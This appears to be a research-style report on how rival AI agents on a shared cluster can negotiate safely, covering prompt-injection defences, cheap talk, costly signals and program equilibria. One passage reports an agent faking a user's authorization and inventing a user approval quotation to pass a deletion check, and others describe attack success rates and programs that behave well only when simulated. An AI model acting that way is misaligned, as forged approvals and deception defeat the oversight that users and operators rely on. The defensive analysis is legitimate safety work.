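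Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends requests related to hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the trained attacker, about 64 percent of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among them, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Messages between agents fighting over a server often mention killed processes and locked accounts, so a filter like this might well send them to the more vulnerable model.

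### A reader with no power to act

A's principal can split A into a reader and an actor. The reader opens B's messages but has no tools, passwords or access to the server. The actor controls A's jobs and accounts but never sees B's words. The reader tells the actor what B wants, and the actor decides what to do.

The split achieves little if the reader passes on a summary in ordinary prose. B's text could cause the reader to include the attack in its summary, which the actor would then trust because it came from the reader. The reader should instead answer a few fixed questions, such as "Does B offer to stop killing processes?", with yes, no or unclear. An ordinary program can check that each answer is one of those three words before the actor sees it.

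B can still cause the reader to give a wrong answer, such as reporting a ceasefire that the message never offered. The actor should therefore respond to the reader's answers only with steps it can undo, such as pausing its watchdog for ten minutes, and should keep its backups whatever the reader reports.

### Knowing who sent the message

Authentication, such as a signature on each message, stops a third agent from forging an offer in B's name or altering the terms of a real one. It does not show that a message is safe to read or true, because B can sign a message that contains an attack or a lie.

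A claim of identity in a message's text is no evidence of who wrote it. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which one agent refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent, not the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with an instruction that opened with the user's name and claimed that the user had written the review. The user had written only the word "post". A safeguard blocked the command. In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it with a quotation it had made up.

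Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and these agents were all on the same side. An enemy would have more reason to try it. A principal's orders should therefore reach A through a channel that B cannot write to, so that A never has to judge from the wording whether an order is genuine.

### The same offer as prose and as a form

The last defence is to restrict what B can send. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents need free-form messages to handle unfamiliar tasks, but such messages also allow new attacks. Traditional software avoids many of these attacks because programs exchange data in rigidly defined formats.

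Suppose B, which works under the account "render", wants a truce with A, which works under the account "index". In free text, B might write:

> I run the image jobs under the account "render". I took your watchdog for an attack, and I'm sorry about the jobs I killed on Tuesday. From now until noon tomorrow, I will stop killing your processes if you stop locking my account. I can't promise more because my operator needs the images by Friday. If something goes wrong, please contact the cluster administrator before you do anything else.

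The offer is clear and reassuring, but B could add a sentence asking A to run a script that "sets up the truce", or hide an instruction in a longer message. The table shows the same offer as a form.

| Field | B's entry | What A's software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | "render" and "index" | The signature belongs to "render" |
| Acts to cease | Killing processes, locking accounts | Both acts are on a list fixed in advance |
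| Conditions | Ends if either side breaks it | The condition is on the list |
| Expiry | Noon tomorrow, universal time | The time falls within the next week |
| Human contact | Cluster administrator | The contact is already in A's own directory |

An ordinary program reads the form and discards it if any entry fails its check. Otherwise, the program describes the offer to A in wording that A's principal wrote beforehand, so B's own words never reach the language model. This works only if every field has a limited set of valid entries, because a box for "other remarks" would let B's words, and any attack in them, reach the model.

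The principal can also test A on every possible offer before the form goes into use, which would be impossible if B could write free prose. For example, if the parties and the contact are fixed, and B chooses one or more of six acts (63 combinations), one of four conditions and one of 24 expiry times, there are 63 × 4 × 24 = 6,048 possible offers.

B can still lie on the form, and it can exploit what the form leaves out. If slowing down a rival's network connection is not on the list, B can do that throughout the truce without breaking it.

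The form also prevents B from explaining itself. B cannot admit its mistake about the watchdog, which may have started the fight, or apologize. It cannot mention the Friday deadline, so A does not learn why B wants such a short truce or when the pressure on the cluster may ease. B also cannot propose anything the designers did not foresee. In Anthropic's shared-server experiment, some agents settled their dispute with a performance contest between their programs, which they could not have arranged on this form.

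A can recover some of this by accepting a letter alongside the form and giving the letter only to the powerless reader. One of the reader's fixed questions could be whether B mistook the watchdog for an attack. If the answer is yes, A can send back a standard description of what the watchdog does. A loses almost nothing by sending it, even if B is lying, as long as the description contains nothing B could use.

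### What each filter costs

A filter that blocks more attacks usually blocks more honest messages too. In this report's first example, A expected 0.5 of the week from fighting and would get 0.6 from a 60–40 split, so an honest offer that reaches A is worth 0.1 to it. Suppose A loses the whole 0.5 if an attack succeeds, and a message that A never receives changes nothing.

Suppose also that attacks succeed 91 percent of the time against unfiltered prose and 18 percent of the time after inspection, as they did when the trained attacker faced Opus 5. Inspection also stops one in five honest offers. The form stops every attack, but half of the honest offers do not fit it. The one-in-five and one-half figures are invented for the example. The table shows A's average gain or loss per message.

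| How A receives messages | One message in five is an attack | Two in five are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | −0.011 | −0.122 |
| Inspects first | +0.046 | +0.012 |
| Accepts only the form | +0.040 | +0.030 |
| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 |

At both of these proportions, A does better to ignore B than to read its messages unprotected. Reading everything is best only if fewer than about one message in twenty is an attack. Inspection is best from there up to one in four, and the form is best above that. A has to estimate the proportion from B's past conduct, and each killed job will raise the estimate. A will therefore tend to move from prose to forms as the fight gets worse, even though B then has the most need to explain that it didn't mean to start the fight.

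## When a message deserves belief

Suppose A receives a truce offer from B that contains no hidden attack. B promises to stop killing A's processes until noon tomorrow. B gave up nothing to make this promise and faces no penalty for breaking it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In Fearon's bargaining model, A learns nothing from cheap talk about how much B would lose by fighting, because B would make the same announcement however large that loss was. In other disputes cheap talk is informative, and A can often tell whether it is by asking what B would gain from being believed.

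### When free messages inform

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally is happy only in the job that suits her, she tells the truth and the employer believes her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she always claims high ability and the employer learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

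On the cluster, B's message "I need the processors at night" is self-signalling if A doesn't mind which half of the day it gets. "My job is urgent" is not self-signalling, because B gets more hours by saying it whether or not it is true.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between, where the sender would like the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth. It shows that the sender then reports only which part of the range the truth lies in. Suppose B's job needs between 0 and 100 hours, with every number equally likely, and A wants to grant exactly what B needs. B would like 10 hours more than it needs, and prefers whichever grant comes closest to that. An exact figure from B is useless to A, because B would add 10 hours if A believed it, and 20 if A subtracted 10 to correct for this.

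B can, however, honestly tell A whether it needs more or less than 30 hours. A then grants the average need in each case, which is 15 hours for "less" and 65 for "more". If B needs 25 hours, it would like 35. B would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but it can only exaggerate by saying "more", which gets it 30 hours more than it wants. Saying "less" gets it only 20 fewer than it wants, so B tells the truth.

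The message becomes less useful as the two sides' interests diverge. If B wanted 25 extra hours or more, A would learn nothing from any message B could send without giving something up. A should therefore not treat a vague answer from B as evasion, since it may be the most precise answer B can credibly give.

Even when B has no reason to lie, A can ignore everything B writes. B then has no reason to write anything meaningful, and A loses nothing by ignoring it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin thought it absurd between people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two AI agents could get stuck in this equilibrium more easily than people. If A's principal has set A to discard text from strangers, B may stop writing, and the principal will see no reason to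 change the setting.

### A promise that an aggressor would also make

If a message is about the sender's plans, it also matters whether the sender will still want to carry them out once the listener believes the message. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing if the sender will. "I'll take port 8080, you take 8081" is both self-signalling and self-committing. B's promise to A to hold back in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is neither, because B wants A to hold back no matter what B intends to do, and B does better by arming even if A believes the promise.

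In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann gave an example of a promise that is self-committing but still uninformative. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag, which requires both of them, and hunting rabbits.

| Artemis hunts | Calliope hunts | Artemis gets | Calliope gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 9 | 9 |
| Stag | Rabbits | 0 | 8 |
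| Rabbits | Stag | 8 | 0 |
| Rabbits | Rabbits | 7 | 7 |

Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis does best by keeping her word. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

These payoffs have the same order as those in Jervis's Stag Hunt, where hunting stag corresponds to holding back and hunting rabbits corresponds to arming. An agent that plans to arm would rather face an unarmed opponent, so it would offer a truce just as a peaceful agent would. The listener also takes a large risk by trusting the offer. In the Stag Hunt, Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5 percent sure that Artemis will.

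Farrell and Rabin found the argument strong but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this on students in Barcelona. One member of each pair sent a written note stating an intended move, and then both chose. Receivers cooperated 94 percent of the time after a note promising cooperation, while only 35 percent of moves were cooperative in games without notes. In a version that used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, senders kept 79 of their 89 promises to cooperate (89 percent), just enough to make trusting them worthwhile.

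The rate of cooperation after a promise fell to 52 percent when senders had to choose their move before writing the note and receivers knew this. The notes also failed in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where 80 percent of them promised cooperation but 90 percent of moves were defections. Charness also cites a weaker result by Clark, Kay and Sefton, who had both players send messages at once. Their players promised cooperation 81 percent of the time and cooperated 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages.

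The order effect suggests that A has less reason to believe B's offer if B wrote it while its kill script was already running than if B had stopped the script first. In the first case, B resembles a sender who had already chosen what to do before writing.

### Language models in a security dilemma

Charness's players were people, and some people keep their word even when it is against their interest. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a similar test on four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

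The payoffs were ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in a single period an agent always does better by attacking. But the agents did not know how many periods there would be, which gave them a reason to keep the peace. Chupilkin ran 80 games of this baseline and 80 of each variation, and each model played 20 games per version.

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in period 1 | Wars with only one attacker |
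|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 (65%) | 51 | 25 |
| Public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 |
| Three players | 65 (81.3%) | 59 | 14 |
| Known end after ten periods | 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. An agent has nothing to lose by attacking in the tenth and last period. If both expect that attack, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The models often spelled out this argument. No game in any version could run past ten periods, so Chupilkin had changed only what the agents knew. A truce with a fixed expiry, such as B's promise to hold off until noon, may lead to the same reasoning. The agents could instead let the truce continue until one of them gives notice.

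Adding messages reduced the number of wars by 18. Chupilkin attributes this to agents using the messages to build trust and make rules. Some GPT-5 agents, for example, proposed that neither side should attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". But the entire difference came from the first period, when wars fell from 51 to 33, and agents saw each other's messages only from the second period on. Peace that survived the first period nearly always lasted, with one later war among the 29 remaining games without messages and one among the 47 with them.

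The content of the messages therefore cannot explain the result. The prospect of talking later may have given agents a reason to prolong the game. Mentioning public messages in the instructions may have primed the models to cooperate. Writing a promise may also have made a model more likely to keep it, even before anyone had read it. Chupilkin's design cannot separate these explanations. A useful follow-up would compare a channel that delivers messages before the first move with one that never delivers them.

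The channel also did little to protect agents that held back when their opponent attacked. Wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but wars with a single attacker rose from 25 to 27. One GPT-5 agent wrote "I'm attacking now", but its attack ended the game before the opponent could read the warning.

The rate of war varied more between models than between games with and without messages. GPT-5 went to war in 95 percent of games without messages and 90 percent of games with them. Gemini's rate fell from 90 to 50 percent and GPT-5 Mini's from 75 to 30, while Sonnet never attacked in either version. An agent in this game would have learned more from knowing which model it faced than from knowing that it could send messages.

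Anthropic's August 2026 study had a less encouraging result. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their overall rewards. Anthropic reports this in a single line, without figures, as an example of how agents with similar contexts and the same underlying model act alike. That is too little evidence to outweigh Chupilkin's 160 games with and without messages, but it suggests that when similar agents communicate, they may agree easily because they reason alike, and then defect together for the same reason.

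In Chupilkin's records of the three-player version, Sonnet described period 10 as a "natural focal point" for defecting together, though nobody had told the agents when the game would end. This hints that the shared background that helps two agents choose the same meeting place can also lead them to defect at the same time.

### Signals that an aggressor would not pay for

B can make itself more believable by doing something that would hurt an aggressor more than a peaceful agent. Suppose B has administrator rights on the cluster and offers to give them up. Being trusted is worth 5 to B. A peaceful B uses the rights only for occasional repairs, so they are worth 1 to it, and giving them up to be trusted leaves it 4 better off. An aggressive B needs them to lock A out, so they are worth 8 to it, and the same trade would leave it 3 worse off.

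| | Gain from being trusted | Cost of giving up the rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful B | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Aggressive B | 5 | 8 | −3 |

Only a peaceful B would make this sacrifice, so A can believe it. The signal works because a peaceful agent would lose less than 5 by sending it, while the other kind would lose more than 5. A large loss is not enough by itself. If B instead wasted processor time worth 4, either kind of agent would come out 1 ahead, so A would learn nothing.

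Taking a risk can also make a message believable. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) developed a theory of how states reassure each other and applied it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose B switches off its watchdog for an hour. B expects a 70% chance that A will respond in kind and a 30% chance that A will use the hour to do damage worth 6, so B's expected loss from damage is 1.8. If a peaceful B values cooperation at 5, it gains 0.7 × 5 − 1.8 = 1.7 on average. An aggressive B would rather have the whole cluster and may value cooperation at only 2. It would lose 0.4 on average, so it leaves the watchdog on.

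*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

However, an aggressive B may want A's trust because it creates an opening for an attack. If that attack is worth 10 to B, switching off the watchdog brings it 0.7 × 10 − 1.8 = 5.2, giving it a stronger incentive to make the gesture than a peaceful B has. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this problem on a much larger scale. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to attack before it acquires such AI.

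Patell and Guest build on Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs by bearing the cost up front, as when they mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break a commitment, as when they make a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Patell and Guest add two more kinds of costly signal from later work. The examples in the table apply all four to the cluster.

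| Kind of signal | When B pays | Whether keeping the promise changes the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | B throws away a day of its own results |
| Tied hands | Later | B pays only if it breaks the promise | B's principal announces the promise to its customers |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | B runs a slow audit program every day |
| Reducible cost | Now | B gets some or all of it back if it keeps the promise | B deposits part of its processor quota with the administrator |

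Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one in their model. In the cluster example, suppose B would lose 3 if A attacked immediately, and a later chance to dominate A is worth 6 to an aggressive B and nothing to a peaceful one. A peaceful B would accept a sunk cost of up to 3 to avoid the attack. An aggressive B would accept up to 9, because it would also keep its chance to dominate. An aggressive B will therefore accept any sunk cost that a peaceful B would. Instalment costs fail to distinguish the two for the same reason.

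A penalty for breaking the promise can still work. If B would gain 6 by exploiting its advantage but lose 7 to the penalty, even an aggressive B leaves the advantage alone. A never finds out which kind of B it faces, but it no longer needs to. Somebody must still be able to impose the penalty, however, and Patell and Guest warn that a state with an overwhelming advantage might no longer care what other states think of it. An agent that has locked everyone else out of the cluster may be equally hard to punish, unless the penalty comes from outside the cluster.

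### What is costly for software

A program loses almost nothing by making many sacrifices that would convince a human opponent. B can delete its attack script and keep a copy. It can shut itself down in protest, and its principal can start another instance a second later. It can give up its administrator rights and get them back with one command. If an aggressive B expects to recover the rights within the day, giving them up might reduce its payoff by 2 instead of 8. It would then gain 3 overall from the sacrifice, and A could no longer tell it from a peaceful agent.

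Effort is a poor signal too. Anthropic noted that sending context takes an agent about as much compute as acting on it, so a long, careful letter does use some of B's computing budget. But an aggressive B would use no more compute than a peaceful B to write the same letter.

Changes to the AI model itself are also easy to reverse. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A state that demonstrated such a refusal to its rivals would also have to show that nobody had altered the model since.

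B's aims may also change. Patell and Guest call this "type shift" when discussing new leaders. B's principal can make the same kind of change overnight by rewriting B's instructions or replacing its model, and Anthropic lists ease of repurposing as one way agents differ from people. Suppose A would lose 3 by fighting now and 12 by being exploited later. A should then keep the peace only if the chance that a peaceful B turns aggressive is at most 3/12, or 25 percent. A signal about B's present aims cannot lower that chance, so A needs one that also constrains B's principal and whatever agent runs next.

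B cannot take back a secret once it has revealed it. In the earlier bargaining example, B knew of a security flaw in A's software but could not prove its strength without losing the ability to exploit the flaw. That loss is useful when B wants to show peaceful intentions. If B reveals the flaw, A can test it and patch it, and no backup will make that attack work again. A peaceful B gives up little by doing this, while an aggressive B gives up its means of attack. However, A can't tell whether B knows of other flaws, and may be alarmed to learn that B had found this one.

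Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that makes a future option difficult or impossible, such as building AI systems that lack a dangerous capability or reliably refuse to use it. They say rivals would have to verify both that the systems they know about meet the guarantee and that no others exist. A would face the second problem if B gave up its rights while B's principal ran another agent under a different account. A system that keeps the guarantee might also help build a successor that does not.

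A narrow guarantee is easier to check. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack with one that disables itself outside a permitted area. The first has to detect whether an attack has taken place, and both sides may try to deceive it. The second only has to track its own location. A rule that B "may write only to its own folder" resembles the second weapon. The administrator can enforce it, and A can test it by asking B to write elsewhere. A rule that B "may use force only in self-defence" would be harder to check, because somebody would have to decide who started the fight.

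Another possibility is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. But if B deposits part of its processor quota until Friday, an aggressive B can behave well until then, collect the quota and attack. Patell and Guest suggest avoiding this with an asset that stays in escrow indefinitely but that its owner can still use. Their example is a stock of AI chips in another country, which the owner operates remotely and the host could seize after a breach. B could do something similar by running its own jobs on a machine that A's principal can switch off.

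Escrow, foreclosure, and self-executing commitments all depend on people or machinery outside B. B's statements about its own character add little credibility, because another agent could produce the same words.

### A defender harmed by its own adviser

Being able to prove everything it says can leave an agent's own side worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which this happens. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each side gets from each choice.

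| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets if the defender is strong | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without any information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from holding back, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

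Suppose the game also includes an AI that knows the defender's strength, can publish proof of it, and wants the best outcome for the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof. The attacker's best choice is then to hold back, and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. If the defender is weak, the AI would prefer to stay silent. But the attacker knows that the AI would have published proof of strength, so it infers from the silence that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. On average the defender now gets (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI.

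The defender would be better off if the AI said nothing, whether the defender is strong or weak. The AI cannot make that policy credible by itself, because it gains by speaking whenever the defender turns out to be strong. Others therefore take silence as a sign of weakness when they know that a strong agent could have proved its strength, an effect called unravelling.

Private advice can do harm in a similar way. In another game that Mattsson and colleagues describe, the AI tells only the defender something useful. The attacker cannot hear the advice but knows that the AI is giving it, and so changes its move. The defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2.

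Mattsson and colleagues note that committing in advance to reveal nothing would restore the original outcome in both games. In the public game, the defender can do even better if the attacker knows that the AI is sometimes unable to speak. Suppose a fault or a rule keeps the AI silent two times in five, whether the defender is strong or weak. After a silence, the attacker believes there is about a 71 percent chance that the defender is weak. A major attack is then worth about 1.57 to the attacker and a minor one about 1.71, so the attacker chooses the minor one. A strong defender gets 3 when the AI can speak and 2 when it cannot, and a weak defender always gets 2. The defender's average payoff is 2.3, which is better than with no AI and much better than with one that can always speak.

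## Binding promises and programs that read each other

In the last example, the defender's AI would have done better to promise silence, but the attacker had no reason to believe the promise. People who want others to rely on their word usually need somebody, such as a court, to punish them for breaking it. A software agent can instead show its opponent the program that will make its decision. If it can also prove that this program is in control, the opponent can work out what the agent will do by reading the code.

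### "If your code equals mine"

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma on the cluster, A and B might each submit a program that decides whether to leave the other's jobs alone tonight (cooperate) or kill them (defect).

| A | B | A gets | B gets |
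|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

In an ordinary single round, each does better by defecting, so both end up with 1. Now suppose both submit this program:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each agent gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A. Tennenholtz called such a combination a program equilibrium. It doesn't depend on later rounds or reputation, because each program already contains the punishment for a breach.

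Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. Many outcomes usually meet this condition, and the theorem does not select one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If A expects B to submit a program that always defects, A can do no better than a payoff of 1.

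The programs have to match exactly. If B's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect, although they would otherwise behave identically. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues warned in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A could include a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to write it beforehand. Two enemies who have barely communicated are unlikely to have agreed on the exact text of a program.

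### Cooperation between different programs

Barasz and colleagues designed programs that search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A program that always defects cannot exploit FairBot, because there is no valid proof that the defector will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

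A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. It states that if a formal system can prove "if a proof of P exists, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". One can prove from the code that if a proof of P exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of P therefore exists. A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when proofs are limited to a certain length, such as a million characters.

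FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste and designed PrudentBot, which defects against such a program but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. An agent that disarmed unconditionally would therefore do badly against PrudentBot. A program that stops fighting only if the other side does would be safer.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler repair, in which each program runs the other and copies its move. On its own this would never finish, because A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and so on. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates immediately with some small probability. If that probability is 5 percent, A's program works like this:

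1. It cooperates immediately 5 percent of the time.
2. Otherwise, it runs a copy of B's program with A's code as the opponent, and waits for the copy's move.
3. The copy of B's program also cooperates immediately 5 percent of the time, and otherwise runs a copy of A's program.
4. Eventually, one of the copies cooperates immediately. This takes 19 simulations on average.
5. The program that ran that copy repeats its move, as does each program further up the chain, until A's original program cooperates.

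B's program goes through the same steps, so both always cooperate. If B instead submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates only 5 percent of the time. B then averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, B does better by defecting only if the probability of immediate cooperation exceeds two-thirds.

The two repairs are compatible. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and, after a small adjustment, with PrudentBot. A and B therefore don't need to agree on a method in advance. The exact-match program still defects against all three.

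With three agents, a program that simulates both of the others starts 1.9 new simulations on average at each step, so their number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines when the simulations stop.

An enemy could also exploit simulation. If B's program can tell when it is being simulated, it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

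### Language models that read each other's programs

Early attempts to have programs analyse each other's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested them on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read one program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To remove clues, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first deleted the comments and the programs' descriptive names, then replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows how often four of the models were right.

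| Model | Original code | Comments and program names removed | Every name scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. These models were less accurate on programs that use random numbers, such as Oesterheld's.

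A system can give its opponent a reason to cooperate even if it sometimes misreads the opponent's program. Suppose A cooperates whenever a model predicts that B's program will cooperate, and the model is right 88 percent of the time. If B cooperates, it gets 3 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 2.64 on average. If B defects, it gets 1 when the model is right and 4 when it is wrong, or 1.36 on average. With these payoffs, B does better by cooperating as long as the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. But the 239 programs were not written to fool a language model, and a hostile B would look for a program that A's model misreads.

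Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the two programs then played ten rounds with access to each other's code. One group of agents had instructions only to maximise their score. A second group had to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third could use deception where it helped. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour.

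Only the deceptive agents often used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead the opponent. They still did not score much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types.

The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat works over ten rounds without reading any code, so the experiment does not show whether language models would reach Tennenholtz's equilibrium in a single round, where reading the code is the only protection.

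Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type of agent would spread if the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. Letting everyone see the code therefore did not ensure that honest agents won.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

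An agent may be unable to prove its strength without exposing a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a war that starts for this reason. The same problem could arise on the cluster. Suppose A and B might fight over the week of computing time. A strong B would win with probability 0.8 and a weak B with probability 0.4, and fighting would reduce each agent's payoff by 0.1. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

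A strong B will accept no less than 0.7 of the week, while a weak B will accept 0.3. If A offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If A offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is weak and gets a fight worth 0.1 when B is strong, which averages 0.55. A therefore offers 0.3, and a strong B fights.

B could prove its strength by letting A inspect its set-up. But A would then also see which of B's two backup machines is unprotected, and could profit by attacking it, in which case B would lose 0.3. After the inspection, A would offer 0.7, the least that a strong B accepts, and then attack the unprotected machine. That would leave B with 0.4, so B prefers to refuse the inspection and fight, which is worth 0.7 to it.

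DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals the secret only to another program that will not misuse it. B's program reads A's and allows the inspection only if A's program will leave the backup machine alone and offer a strong B, say, 0.8. A strong B then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and A gets 0.2 instead of 0.1. A weak B still gets 0.3. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can avoid the waste caused by private information even when the ordinary ability to prove one's secrets is not enough.

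They also showed how to build such programs by extending Oesterheld's simulation method. Because the programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, a player can gain a little by cheating. If they do so with a probability of 1 percent at each step, the gain from cheating is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

If B's secret is in its code, showing the code reveals the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that both agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment. The copies would read each other in full but report back only what both programs allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it. In 2023 they wrote that no existing AI system or human institution had the transparency and ability to commit that their scheme requires.

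### Fighting over a harmless substitute

Sometimes the principals know that their agents may fight but cannot predict how often or agree on a fair settlement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, showed that the principals can still make the fight less harmful. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a delegate, who can either demand the desert or refrain. Each country does better by giving its delegate an army, whatever the other does, so both do, and if both delegates demand the desert, there is a war.

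Suppose both countries instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country has given the same ones. Otherwise, the delegate takes the army and demands the desert. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Aliceland's delegate | Bobbesia's delegate | With armies | What the delegates act on without armies | What the countries get without armies |
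|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Demands | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Demands | Refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Refrains | Demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Refrains | Refrains | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates will make the same choices. If they would have gone to war one time in ten, they now both claim the desert one time in ten, but unarmed. Each country gains 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average, and neither does worse in any of the four cases. Economists call a change that leaves nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this one safe because it holds however the delegates play, so the countries do not need to know how often their delegates would have fought.

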